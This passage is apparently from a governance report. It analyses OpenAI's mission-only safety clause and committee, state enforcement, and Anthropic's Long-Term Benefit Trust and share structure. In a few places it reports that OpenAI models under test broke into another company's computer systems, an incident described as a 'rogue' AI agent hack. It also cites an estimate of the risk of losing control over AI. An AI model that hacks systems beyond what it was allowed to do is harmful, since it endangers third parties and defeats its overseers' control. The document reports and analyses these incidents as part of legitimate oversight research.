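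In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares Google's ordinary corporate structure with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that all three companies ultimately resolve any tension "in favor of financial interest." That conclusion is too sweeping, because Anthropic lost government business in 2026 by refusing certain surveillance and weapons uses. But the refusal is not good evidence for the PBC form, because the business judgment rule would probably have protected Google's directors if they had refused the same work.

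France has tried to make such commitments easier to check. Since 2019, a French company can call itself a *société à mission* (a company with a mission) if its articles of association state a purpose along with social and environmental goals. A mission committee, separate from the board and including at least one employee, monitors progress, although small companies can appoint a single person instead. An independent body checks whether the company is meeting its goals and publishes its opinion. If the company falls short, a public prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to make it stop using the label. Outsiders therefore have a right in France that they lack in Delaware, but the company loses only the label, and the court cannot use this procedure to stop a dangerous product. The status also does not protect managers from unhappy investors. Danone, the food company, adopted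 it in June 2020 with the support of more than 99% of the votes cast. Less than nine months later, after investment funds complained about its weak financial results, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed the change.

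## OpenAI's clause: a duty to consider only the mission on safety

Directors of a standard public benefit corporation (PBC) can decide how much weight to give safety. OpenAI's directors have had less freedom since October 2025, at least on paper. On safety and security questions, they must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. No other major AI developer has come closer to writing a duty of containment into its charter.

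### What the clause replaced

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2018 it published a statement of principles, the OpenAI Charter, which says that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

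Latsonas doubts that such a broad duty could bind anyone. A fiduciary duty normally protects identifiable people who can sue over a breach, and a company can't create one just by announcing it. But OpenAI's declaration had some legal basis, because directors of a nonprofit must serve its charitable purpose and state attorneys general can sue them if they don't.

The OpenAI Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project takes safety seriously, shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building AGI first.

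In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise the billions of dollars it expected to need. The subsidiary became a limited liability company (LLC), which the nonprofit managed through another entity it wholly owned. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition that includes a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from AI safety groups, quotes the LLC's operating agreement, under which the company's duty to the mission and the OpenAI Charter takes "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit." This applied to every decision, not only those about safety.

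OpenAI could write this rule easily because an LLC's members set most of its rules by contract. Delaware's LLC statute lets them expand, restrict or eliminate a manager's fiduciary duties in the operating agreement. They cannot remove the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing, which stops one party from using gaps in the contract to cheat another.

A corporation has much less freedom. Its directors' duties come from statutes and court decisions, and its charter can adjust them only if the change is not "contrary to the laws of this State." The legislature has approved some adjustments, such as the clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. The usual reason for the stricter rule is that people buy shares without negotiating the terms, so they rely on directors owing much the same duties at every corporation.

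In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the LLC into a PBC and leaving the nonprofit to run charitable projects. Delaware's attorney general had already begun a review, and critics objected that the nonprofit would lose control of the technology. On May 5, 2025, the company announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge after all. OpenAI (2025) explained the decision ten days later in a letter to California's attorney general.

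Not For Private Gain had argued on May 12, in response to the announcement, that control over board seats would not be enough. A director whom the nonprofit appointed to a standard PBC would still have to balance the mission against profit, and she might honestly conclude that profit should come first. The nonprofit could dismiss her, but her replacement would have the same duty. The coalition therefore asked the attorneys general to require a charter clause that put the mission first in all decisions. The attorneys general obtained such a clause, but only for decisions about safety and security.

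### The October 2025 terms

The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because they supervise charities, and a charity owned the business. They agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for 20 concessions. OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the new company's shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors the rest.

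OpenAI Group's charter requires the board to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise," according to an agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). The board may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest." That last phrase would also rule out the convenience of a business partner, the wishes of employees who own shares, and a director's stake in a supplier.

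| Structure | Safety and security decisions | Other decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's LLC, until 2025 | Mission before profit | Mission before profit |
| Standard PBC | Balance profit, people affected and public benefit | The same balance |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Mission only | The standard PBC balance |

The agreement backs the clause with a Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board rather than the board of the business. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models," even when the company's own safety thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI Group must also sign a contract with the nonprofit that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

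The committee's chair cannot sit on the board of OpenAI Group but can attend all the board's meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has been chair since before the restructuring.

The nonprofit also has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, through a special class of shares, Class N. It shares the power to dismiss them with the other stockholders. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

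Investors would find it difficult to remove directors. If the Foundation voted its 26% against them and every share had one vote, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to agree. They could then remove three directors in a year from a board of nine, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. But the Foundation's percentage will fall as OpenAI issues new shares, which would make removal easier. Even a remote threat of removal gives a director some reason to keep large investors content.

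### The three-month delay under the clause

In the worked example, an ordinary company's lawyer would want the minutes to give a business reason for the decision. If OpenAI's directors faced the same decision, their lawyer should want that reason taken out, because they are not allowed to base a safety decision on money.

The directors would have to ignore the $1.1 billion that stockholders expect to gain from releasing the model on Monday. The release would leave everyone else $6.1 billion worse off on average, so a board that measured the mission by these figures would wait. The board could also withdraw the company's main product permanently if it concluded the product was too dangerous, without having to pretend that this served stockholders.

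The clause could make a board slightly too cautious. Directors who ignored stockholders would release the model only if the risk of disaster were below about 0.033%, but the public as a whole, including stockholders, would be better off with an early release at any risk below 0.05%. A profit-seeking board would err much further in the other direction, accepting a risk of up to 0.22%.

The clause governs what directors may consider in safety decisions. It doesn't require them to delay a dangerous model, and it doesn't set a level of risk at which they must stop. A board that considered only the mission and sincerely thought releasing such a model would help humanity would have complied.

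### The wording

OpenAI has not published a definition of "safety and security issues." The phrase must cover a decision to release a model that might help someone make a pathogen. It is less clear whether it covers lobbying against a safety bill, cutting the safety staff's budget or signing a contract for computing power that would make stopping later ruinous. Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the clause does not expressly extend to lobbying, where the company's commercial interests may also conflict with its mission.

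In most cases, OpenAI's managers or the board of OpenAI Group will decide whether a question counts as safety or commercial. If they treat it as commercial, they can weigh profit against the mission in the usual way. One check is that the agreement expressly applies the clause to everything the committee does in its official role and to the board's decisions on the same matters. On a natural reading, the committee could bring a disputed question under the clause by taking it up.

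The committee's exact powers are also hard to establish because the agreement refers to a September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board and to the contract with OpenAI Group, neither of which OpenAI had published by September 2026. The agreement expressly mentions halting the release of a model, but containment, as Suleyman and Bhaskar define it, must be possible at any stage, and a model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment," so it could argue that stopping a training run is a mitigation measure, but the text is unclear on this point.

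A larger problem is that directors can read the mission to "ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity" as a reason to go faster, since an earlier model might mean earlier medicines. The OpenAI Charter partly supports this reading, because it states that OpenAI must be at the leading edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society. Staying there takes money, so although directors may not count the $2 billion from early release as a benefit to stockholders, they could count it as the means to build the next model before a less careful rival does. In the worked example, even a board that cares only about humanity might release a model for that reason.

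Not For Private Gain's *AN OPEN LETTER* rejects part of this argument. OpenAI is trying to build AGI, but its legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. The promise to stop and help another project makes sense only on that reading. OpenAI Group must publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission, and critics can cite that document. But the promise is not in the company's corporate charter, so Not For Private Gain concludes that it is not legally binding on the company.

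The LLC agreement had described the mission as ensuring that "safe" AGI is developed and benefits everyone, but the mission no longer includes the word "safe". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the mission statement on its tax forms six times in nine filings and removed the last reference to safety in the 2025 form. The change matters less than it may appear to, because the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not its tax form, defines the mission, and a technology that causes a catastrophe does not benefit humanity. However, directors who disagree over how much risk is acceptable can no longer cite the word "safe" in the mission.

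### One set of directors, two boards

By late 2026, nine of the eleven members of the nonprofit's board also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. OpenAI defends this overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance." The overlap should cause little legal difficulty on safety decisions, since directors must serve the mission in either role. But it creates a conflict of interest when the nonprofit has to judge the business. If OpenAI Group's directors released a dangerous model for money, the nonprofit's board would have to decide whether to dismiss them, and most of its members would be among those directors.

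The agreement requires directors who hold both positions to take yearly training on their separate duties. Outside lawyers and OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer provide the training. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, says of directors in this position that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Some directors also have interests in companies that deal with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the restructuring, cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Sam Altman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Altman, who is both chief executive and a director, has testified that he stayed out of key discussions with companies he had invested in. The clause would forbid directors to consider such holdings when they decide a safety question, but it cannot stop the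 holdings from influencing them.

The nonprofit has its own financial interest. In the worked example, a foundation with 26% of the company would expect to gain about $286 million from early release, and it could spend that money on curing diseases. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, the clause, read literally, would stop OpenAI Group's directors from considering this gain. They might argue that money for medical research is part of the mission.

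The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, which pays out if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. At the restructuring, its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which valued the whole company at $500 billion. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise would value the company at about $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could make the committee favor speed when the public needs caution. The warrant would probably have little influence on a decision about any one delay, since three months is a small part of 15 years, but it would have much more influence on a decision about a permanent shutdown.

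### Would the clause survive a stockholder's challenge?

No court has ruled on the clause. Suppose the committee blocks a model for a year and an investor sues, arguing that the clause is void. The investor's best argument would be that the clause conflicts with the PBC statute, which a charter can't contradict. The statute requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests, but the clause forbids them to consider stockholders' financial interests at all in safety decisions.

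OpenAI's lawyers anticipated some of this, since the agreement describes the clause as consistent with section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law. That section gives the board authority to manage the company "except as may be otherwise provided" in the corporation statute or the charter. Founders can use this exception to transfer some of the board's powers and duties to other people. The investor could reply that transferring a duty is different from deleting part of it, and that under section 361 the special rules for PBCs prevail where they differ from general corporation law.

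The better defense is that the statute requires directors to balance the three interests across the company as a whole, not in every decision. OpenAI Group does this by having directors consider only the mission on safety questions and letting them consider profit on others. Investors also bought their shares with this clause in the charter. Laster's opinion in *McRitchie* offers some support, because he thought founders could write a broader purpose into an ordinary company's charter.

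This defense works because the clause is narrow. Not For Private Gain had asked for a version that put the mission first in every decision, which would have been harder to reconcile with a statute that requires balance.

The committee's approval right comes from a contract rather than the charter. In a 2024 case about the investment bank Moelis, Laster ruled that a company could not by contract give its founder vetoes so broad that the board no longer managed the business. Within months, Delaware's legislature amended the statute to permit such contracts with stockholders. The Foundation is a stockholder, so the amendment probably covers its contract with OpenAI Group.

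An investor who persuaded a court to strike down the mission-only clause would gain little, because the directors would return to the standard balancing duty, and a court would almost certainly uphold a year's delay under that duty too. The clause makes the most difference when directors release a dangerous model to make money. A standard PBC board could defend that decision as a reasonable balance, while OpenAI's directors would have breached their charter. A director who ignored the clause may therefore have more need than an investor to have it struck down.

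### Who can enforce it

The people the mission is supposed to benefit cannot sue. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) accepts that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity."

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the nonprofit, so their power over the business is indirect. They could sue the nonprofit's directors for keeping OpenAI Group directors who undermine the mission, or for letting a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. They would have to prove that the nonprofit's directors had breached their own duties, which would be hard if the board had kept careful minutes.

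California can also sue directly under its agreement with OpenAI, and disputes go to a state court in San Francisco. Nobody outside the agreement can enforce it. It sets no fines, and a future attorney general could end it with OpenAI's consent. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before approving a change to OpenAI Group's mission, but the list of changes that require this notice doesn't expressly include deleting the mission-only clause. The nonprofit would have to approve the deletion, and the attorney general could object that OpenAI had broken its promise to have such a clause, though perhaps only after the deletion.

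California has some reason to be lenient with OpenAI. The agreement opens with praise for the thousands of jobs and the tax revenue that the company brings to the state, and the first of its terms keeps the company's headquarters there. An official who wants a company to stay and grow may hesitate to demand that it withdraw its main product.

Attorney General Rob Bonta nonetheless sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports that Bonta's office opened an investigation in September 2026 after a security incident involving OpenAI's models, and then subpoenaed the company. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations and endangering public and private computer systems. The suit will test the mission-only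 clause only if it relies on the 2025 agreement or on the nonprofit's duties. A claim under a general consumer or safety law could succeed without the court examining what the directors considered.

The nonprofit is the other likely enforcer. It can dismiss OpenAI Group's directors without going to court, and its 26% stake far exceeds the threshold for suing over the balancing duty as a stockholder. Microsoft also holds enough stock to sue, but it would usually profit from an early release. A small stockholder might argue that the threshold doesn't apply because she is enforcing a specific charter clause, not the balancing duty. No court has decided that question either, and she would still need evidence of the board's reasons.

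### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's earlier promises by suing OpenAI and Altman over the shift toward profit. He had co-founded the nonprofit and donated to it before he left, and he later started a competing AI company. His claims included breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). Dunya News' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal as an officer and director. Altman rejected the claims.

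The case went to trial in federal court in California in the spring of 2026. On May 18 the jury found against Musk because he had sued too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charitable mission. Musk's claims concerned promises made years before the mission-only clause existed and were not based on it.

The result shows how poorly private lawsuits protect a mission that changes gradually. OpenAI moved from a pure nonprofit to a business with outside investors in several steps over a decade, and a donor who accepts the early steps may be too late to sue when a later one alarms him. Even donors who sue in time usually have no right to enforce a charity's purpose. Musk's rivalry with OpenAI also made it difficult to tell whether he was defending the public or his own company.

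The trial brought out evidence that OpenAI had not volunteered. Directors testified under oath about how the nonprofit supervised the business, and their testimony is the main public source on what the Safety and Security Committee has done.

### The committee's record

Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter's testimony that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He said that on many other occasions the committee effectively delayed a model by requesting more data before a final review. He also testified that nobody resisted when the committee used its authority.

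This is evidence of restraint, and better evidence than most companies can offer, but it doesn't show which models the committee delayed, for how long, or at what cost. Managers may have cooperated because they respected the committee, or because a delay of a few days cost them little. A three-month delay with $2 billion at stake would be a harder test of their cooperation.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, a group of staff assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman or someone he designates then makes the final decision on whether the model is safe enough, although the committee can intervene. Altman is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

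In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's computer systems. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Bonta blames the break-in on a lack of safeguards. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only clause, citing the break-in and other incidents.

The incident alone is weak evidence of a breach. Directors could consider only the mission and still supervise badly, and employees make most decisions about how to test a model without consulting the board. Whether the committee knew of earlier warning signs matters more. By September 2026, OpenAI had not said publicly whether it did, though it said the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

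If managers had told the committee, its members had to consider only the mission when deciding what to do, and their minutes should show how they did so. If nobody had told them, they had no decision for the mission-only clause to govern, and the failure would look more like the one at Blue Bell.

Part-time directors are unlikely to find such problems on their own. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business, although OpenAI Group must supply the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. The nonprofit also had no chief executive as of September 2026. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and OpenAI Group as the part that "ensures safety." He was answering a question about safety research, so the remark may not reflect his full view of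 the nonprofit's role.

OpenAI has held back models on its own initiative. In August 2026 it paused some training and testing because a forthcoming model, Astra, was approaching the level of hacking ability that its Preparedness Framework classes as critical. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. The framework had no ready-made safeguards for that level, so OpenAI had to devise them as it went along.

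It had also published a narrower policy in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and with European rules. A breach of that policy can bring penalties under SB 53. The policy omits the Preparedness Framework's promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level, so breaking that promise might not violate the statute. Under the mission-only duty, directors who consider whether to stop must still disregard stockholders' financial interests, whatever OpenAI leaves out of its published policies.

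### Paul Christiano, the annual report and the stock market

The restructuring terms gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. It announced Paul Christiano's appointment on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests until 2021 and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

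Christiano (2026) expresses far more worry than directors usually admit to. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level.

A director who holds those beliefs and may consider only the mission seems to have a strong case for stopping, although the estimate covers the whole industry and OpenAI's rivals would still pose a risk if it stopped. Christiano thinks an acceptable level of safety requires coordination within and between countries, but he also wants developers to slow down on their own when necessary. Another director could accept the same duty, estimate the risk to be a hundredth as high, and vote to continue. The clause gives the board no way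 to settle that disagreement except by a vote.

OpenAI Group must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and outsiders were supposed to learn more from these reports. It had published none by September 2026, when the first was nearly due. Not For Private Gain wants the report to define "safety and security," disclose when the committee has delayed a model, and explain what the committee knew before the July incident. The agreement requires none of those details, so OpenAI could comply with a report that mostly describes its charitable grants.

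OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. A listing would bring in stockholders who had no part in the 2025 bargain and might press to change it. The nonprofit can refuse to approve any new class of shares with voting rights on directors, except certain shares issued in acquisitions, so it can keep control of the board. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's power over board seats and the committee's contract will survive the listing.

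## Anthropic's trust: changing who chooses the directors

OpenAI changed what its directors may consider when deciding safety questions, whereas Anthropic kept the standard balancing duty and changed who appoints the directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove the holders of four of the seven board seats.

The choice of directors matters because the balancing duty lets them decide how much weight to give losses to outsiders. Whoever appoints the directors can look for people who would give those losses a lot of weight.

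### Why Anthropic created the trust

Anthropic gave its reasons in 2023. The PBC form permits directors to serve the public, but Anthropic thought permission was not enough, because directors still answer only to stockholders and are often paid in shares. It expected this lack of accountability to the public to matter most for a technology with large externalities, and believed AI's externalities could be larger than those of any earlier technology.

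Anthropic expected the trust to intervene in extreme events, not in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, the trust could ensure that the company's leaders had an incentive to check new models carefully for catastrophic risks, instead of putting first place in the market above everything else.

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. It adopted the present form in 2023, along with a schedule that gave the trust one of five board seats at first, then two, then three, as time passed and the company raised more money. At the same time, it gave newer investors a seat of their own.

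### A trust without beneficiaries

In most trusts, trustees look after property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, a kind allowed by Delaware law in which trustees pursue a goal instead. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, lawyers who helped to design it, explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the trust's purpose matches the company's. The trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects.

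The trust has five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. The trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments, but they make the final choice.

Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, so a profitable release does not make them richer. The founders are in a different position. Each owns about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, and someone with that share of the company in the worked example would expect to gain about $16 million from releasing the model on Monday. (Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity.)

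In October 2026, the only original trustee still serving was the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment that month in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

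None of the four trustees is known mainly for research on AI safety. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, was among the first trustees but left in 2024. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Their backgrounds may be adequate for choosing directors, since experience of large institutions helps in judging who will stand up to a chief executive, but are a weakness if the trustees have to decide for themselves whether the safety staff are right about a dangerous model.

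An agreement with Anthropic gives the trustees a broad right to request information and resources from the company. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

### What trustees and directors owe

A director the trust elects owes the same balancing duty as any other PBC director. She is not the trust's agent, and she could not defend a vote by showing that the trustees told her how to cast it.

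Suppose she votes for the three-month delay and records that she did not consider the cost to stockholders. At OpenAI, the mission-only clause would require her to disregard that cost. At Anthropic, she would breach the balancing duty, even though a trust with a public purpose had put her on the board.

The trustees must also balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests, because their purpose includes both. A trustee who tried to remove every director who cared about revenue would be misusing her power. The trust changes the board's incentives but not its legal goal. A director who rushes out a dangerous model may lose her seat, whereas at an ordinary company she would be more likely to lose it for delaying the release.

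The trustees' own duties are difficult to enforce. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the trust agreement lets the trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' special share enforce its terms. Other stockholders can do so only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that much until the lawsuit ends.

At the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, 10% of the whole company was worth $175 billion. Qualifying would cost less than that because nonvoting shares do not count, but nobody who first bought shares in the November 2026 listing can qualify before November 2027. A shareholder needs only $2 million in shares to sue over the balancing duty. Members of the public cannot bring either claim, and the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit have no comparable role here because the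 trust is not a charity.

### Who votes on what since the listing

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which it described in the preliminary prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) examines them in detail in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share on general matters, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
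| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes the trust's directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

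(Anthropic's Class N has nothing to do with OpenAI's.)

The trust fills four of the seven board seats, the founders decide who fills the other three, and investors no longer control a seat. The 50.1% does not apply to the trust's seats. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the founders' votes and the trust's powers together as if they were shares of one vote. Sharma notes that one of the trust's four seats has additional approval requirements. If that approval must come from outside the trust, the trustees can freely fill only three of the seven seats.

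Issuing more shares cannot dilute the founders' vote, and a founder can give away 98% of her stock and still take part in that vote. The founders vote the Class F share as a group. If a majority of them cannot agree, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares. If the founders split over a dangerous technology, ordinary investors could therefore decide the matter, at least on questions that go to a stockholder vote.

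Major changes, such as a merger or giving up PBC status, need approval from both the board and the stockholders. The trust's directors hold most of the board seats, and the founders' 50.1% is normally enough for stockholder approval. Neither the trust nor the founders could therefore easily sell the company to a reckless buyer if the other objected.

The trust's share has no end date, but the Class F share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. This would slow any investor trying to take over the seats that the trust does not fill. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from that point. The trust's quality will therefore matter more then than it does now, and trustees who are not yet known will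 be choosing their successors.

Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and do not require it to have an independent nominating and governance committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

### Who can overrule the trust

Accounts of the trust differ, largely because its structure changed. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend it. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders. They could also agree one with the directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" for an experimental design, and said the majority required would rise as the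 trust gained power.

On October 7, 2026, shortly before the prospectus appeared, the pseudonymous writer loops found no such override in the company's charter (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). The charter required the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes to convert the trust's share into ordinary stock. The writer inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

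Anthropic filed that agreement with its preliminary prospectus on October 26. Two days later, Mowshowitz interpreted the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The share classes fit this reading. Employees' Class E shares carry no economic rights and give them votes only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections, so the shares would be a natural way to give staff a say in an override.

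The founder-and-employee version better describes the company since its November listing, because it comes from the documents Anthropic wrote for that listing. The investors' override was part of the earlier structure. This is still somewhat uncertain, since the October prospectus was preliminary and Mowshowitz's one-line summary does not give the size of the majority needed.

The change makes the trust safer from outside investors, because a group of funds angry about a delay can no longer expect to remove the trust with their own votes. But the people who can now overrule the trust include the managers whom its directors supervise. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive for insisting on a dangerous release, he and his sister, who are two of the seven founders, would need only two more founders to control the Class F share. They would also need the employees,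 who might support him, as most of OpenAI's staff supported their chief executive when the board dismissed him in November 2023.

Anthropic's founders and staff may care more about safety than any investor would. Many joined for that reason, and the founders created the trust. If so, the override would do little harm, but also little good, because the trust is most useful when the founders are wrong.

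### Could anyone stop a release on Monday?

Suppose Anthropic's safety staff report on a Friday that they need three more months to test a model, and managers still plan to release it on Monday.

Management makes the first decision. Sharma explains that under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's main safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment of a model's risks is adequate and whether the plan to release it is acceptable. According to the prospectus, a specialist team also checks before each release whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks.

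If the two officials approve the release, the board can still forbid it, because managers work under the board's authority. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. When Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Narasimhan, it stressed that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. He comes from an industry where nobody may sell a product until a regulator has seen the tests. However, Sharma describes the committee as helping to oversee safety, whereas OpenAI's committee has the stronger, express power to halt a release.

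On a full board, the trust's directors could block the release by four votes to three if they all agreed. But Jay Kreps resigned from one of their seats in May 2026, and loops found it still empty in early October. The remaining six directors could split three to three. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Amodei, would break the tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Owning shares does not by itself count as a conflict under the PBC statute, so he could probably have cast the deciding vote for the release. The prospectus calls the trust's directors a majority of the "authorized" board, which includes vacant seats.

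The trust cannot order the company to wait. According to Popular AI, the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. They could call the directors over the weekend, advise them to vote for a delay and threaten to replace them. If the directors refused, the trustees could appoint others who might withdraw the model later. Withdrawing it would help if the danger came from a product on Anthropic's own servers, but not if the company had published the model's weights.

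The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain major actions. Loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to press the directors but no power to forbid the transfer.

*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. It can do so in at least one situation. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a model mainly because it would add relatively little to the risks that other companies' AI already creates, the Responsible Scaling Policy requires both the board and the trust to explicitly approve the risk report.

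Directors who profit from a release are most likely to deceive themselves when they argue that a rival will release anyway. Requiring approval from people with no shares when that argument is used is a sensible safeguard. But managers can avoid the requirement by justifying the release on other grounds, such as the strength of their own precautions. The requirement also comes from a company policy, which is easier to change than a charter, as Anthropic showed when it loosened its safety commitments in February 2026.

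Stockholders have almost no role in a decision made over a weekend. The founders could use the Class F share to replace the three directors they elect, but they could not replace the trust's four directors. Other investors would have to go to court.

Business partners have no vote on the release but could still influence it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A delay that made Anthropic miss a target might cost the company far more than the $2 billion in the worked example.

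Sharma thinks investors should still ask Anthropic several questions, including how it would settle a disagreement among managers, the board and the trust, and who ensures that the required approvals arrive before a release. He wants AI companies to write down who can pause a release, what evidence triggers the pause and who can override it, and to record the reasons before the model goes out. He also wants finance chiefs to calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve any launch. A board that already had this figure would find the three-month delay much easier to choose, because it would know the company could afford it.

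### Is the trust powerless?

Soon after Anthropic announced the trust, critics began arguing that the company had not shown the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Anthropic had said that stockholders could change or abolish the trust if enough of them agreed, but it had not published the trust agreement, and outsiders could not tell how many votes that took or who held them. The critics also pointed out that two of the five trustees left within a year and that the trust was slow to replace them.

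One answer is that the trust can have real power even if others can eventually abolish it. Abolishing it would take time and organization, and would alarm staff, customers and regulators. Trustees who expected to lose could resign publicly and explain why. The design also made the override harder to use as the trust grew stronger, which suggests that Anthropic intended the override for correcting early mistakes.

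Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend it to others. By 2026 it spoke more confidently. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and stressed that trustees are independent of both management and investors (Anthropic, 2026).

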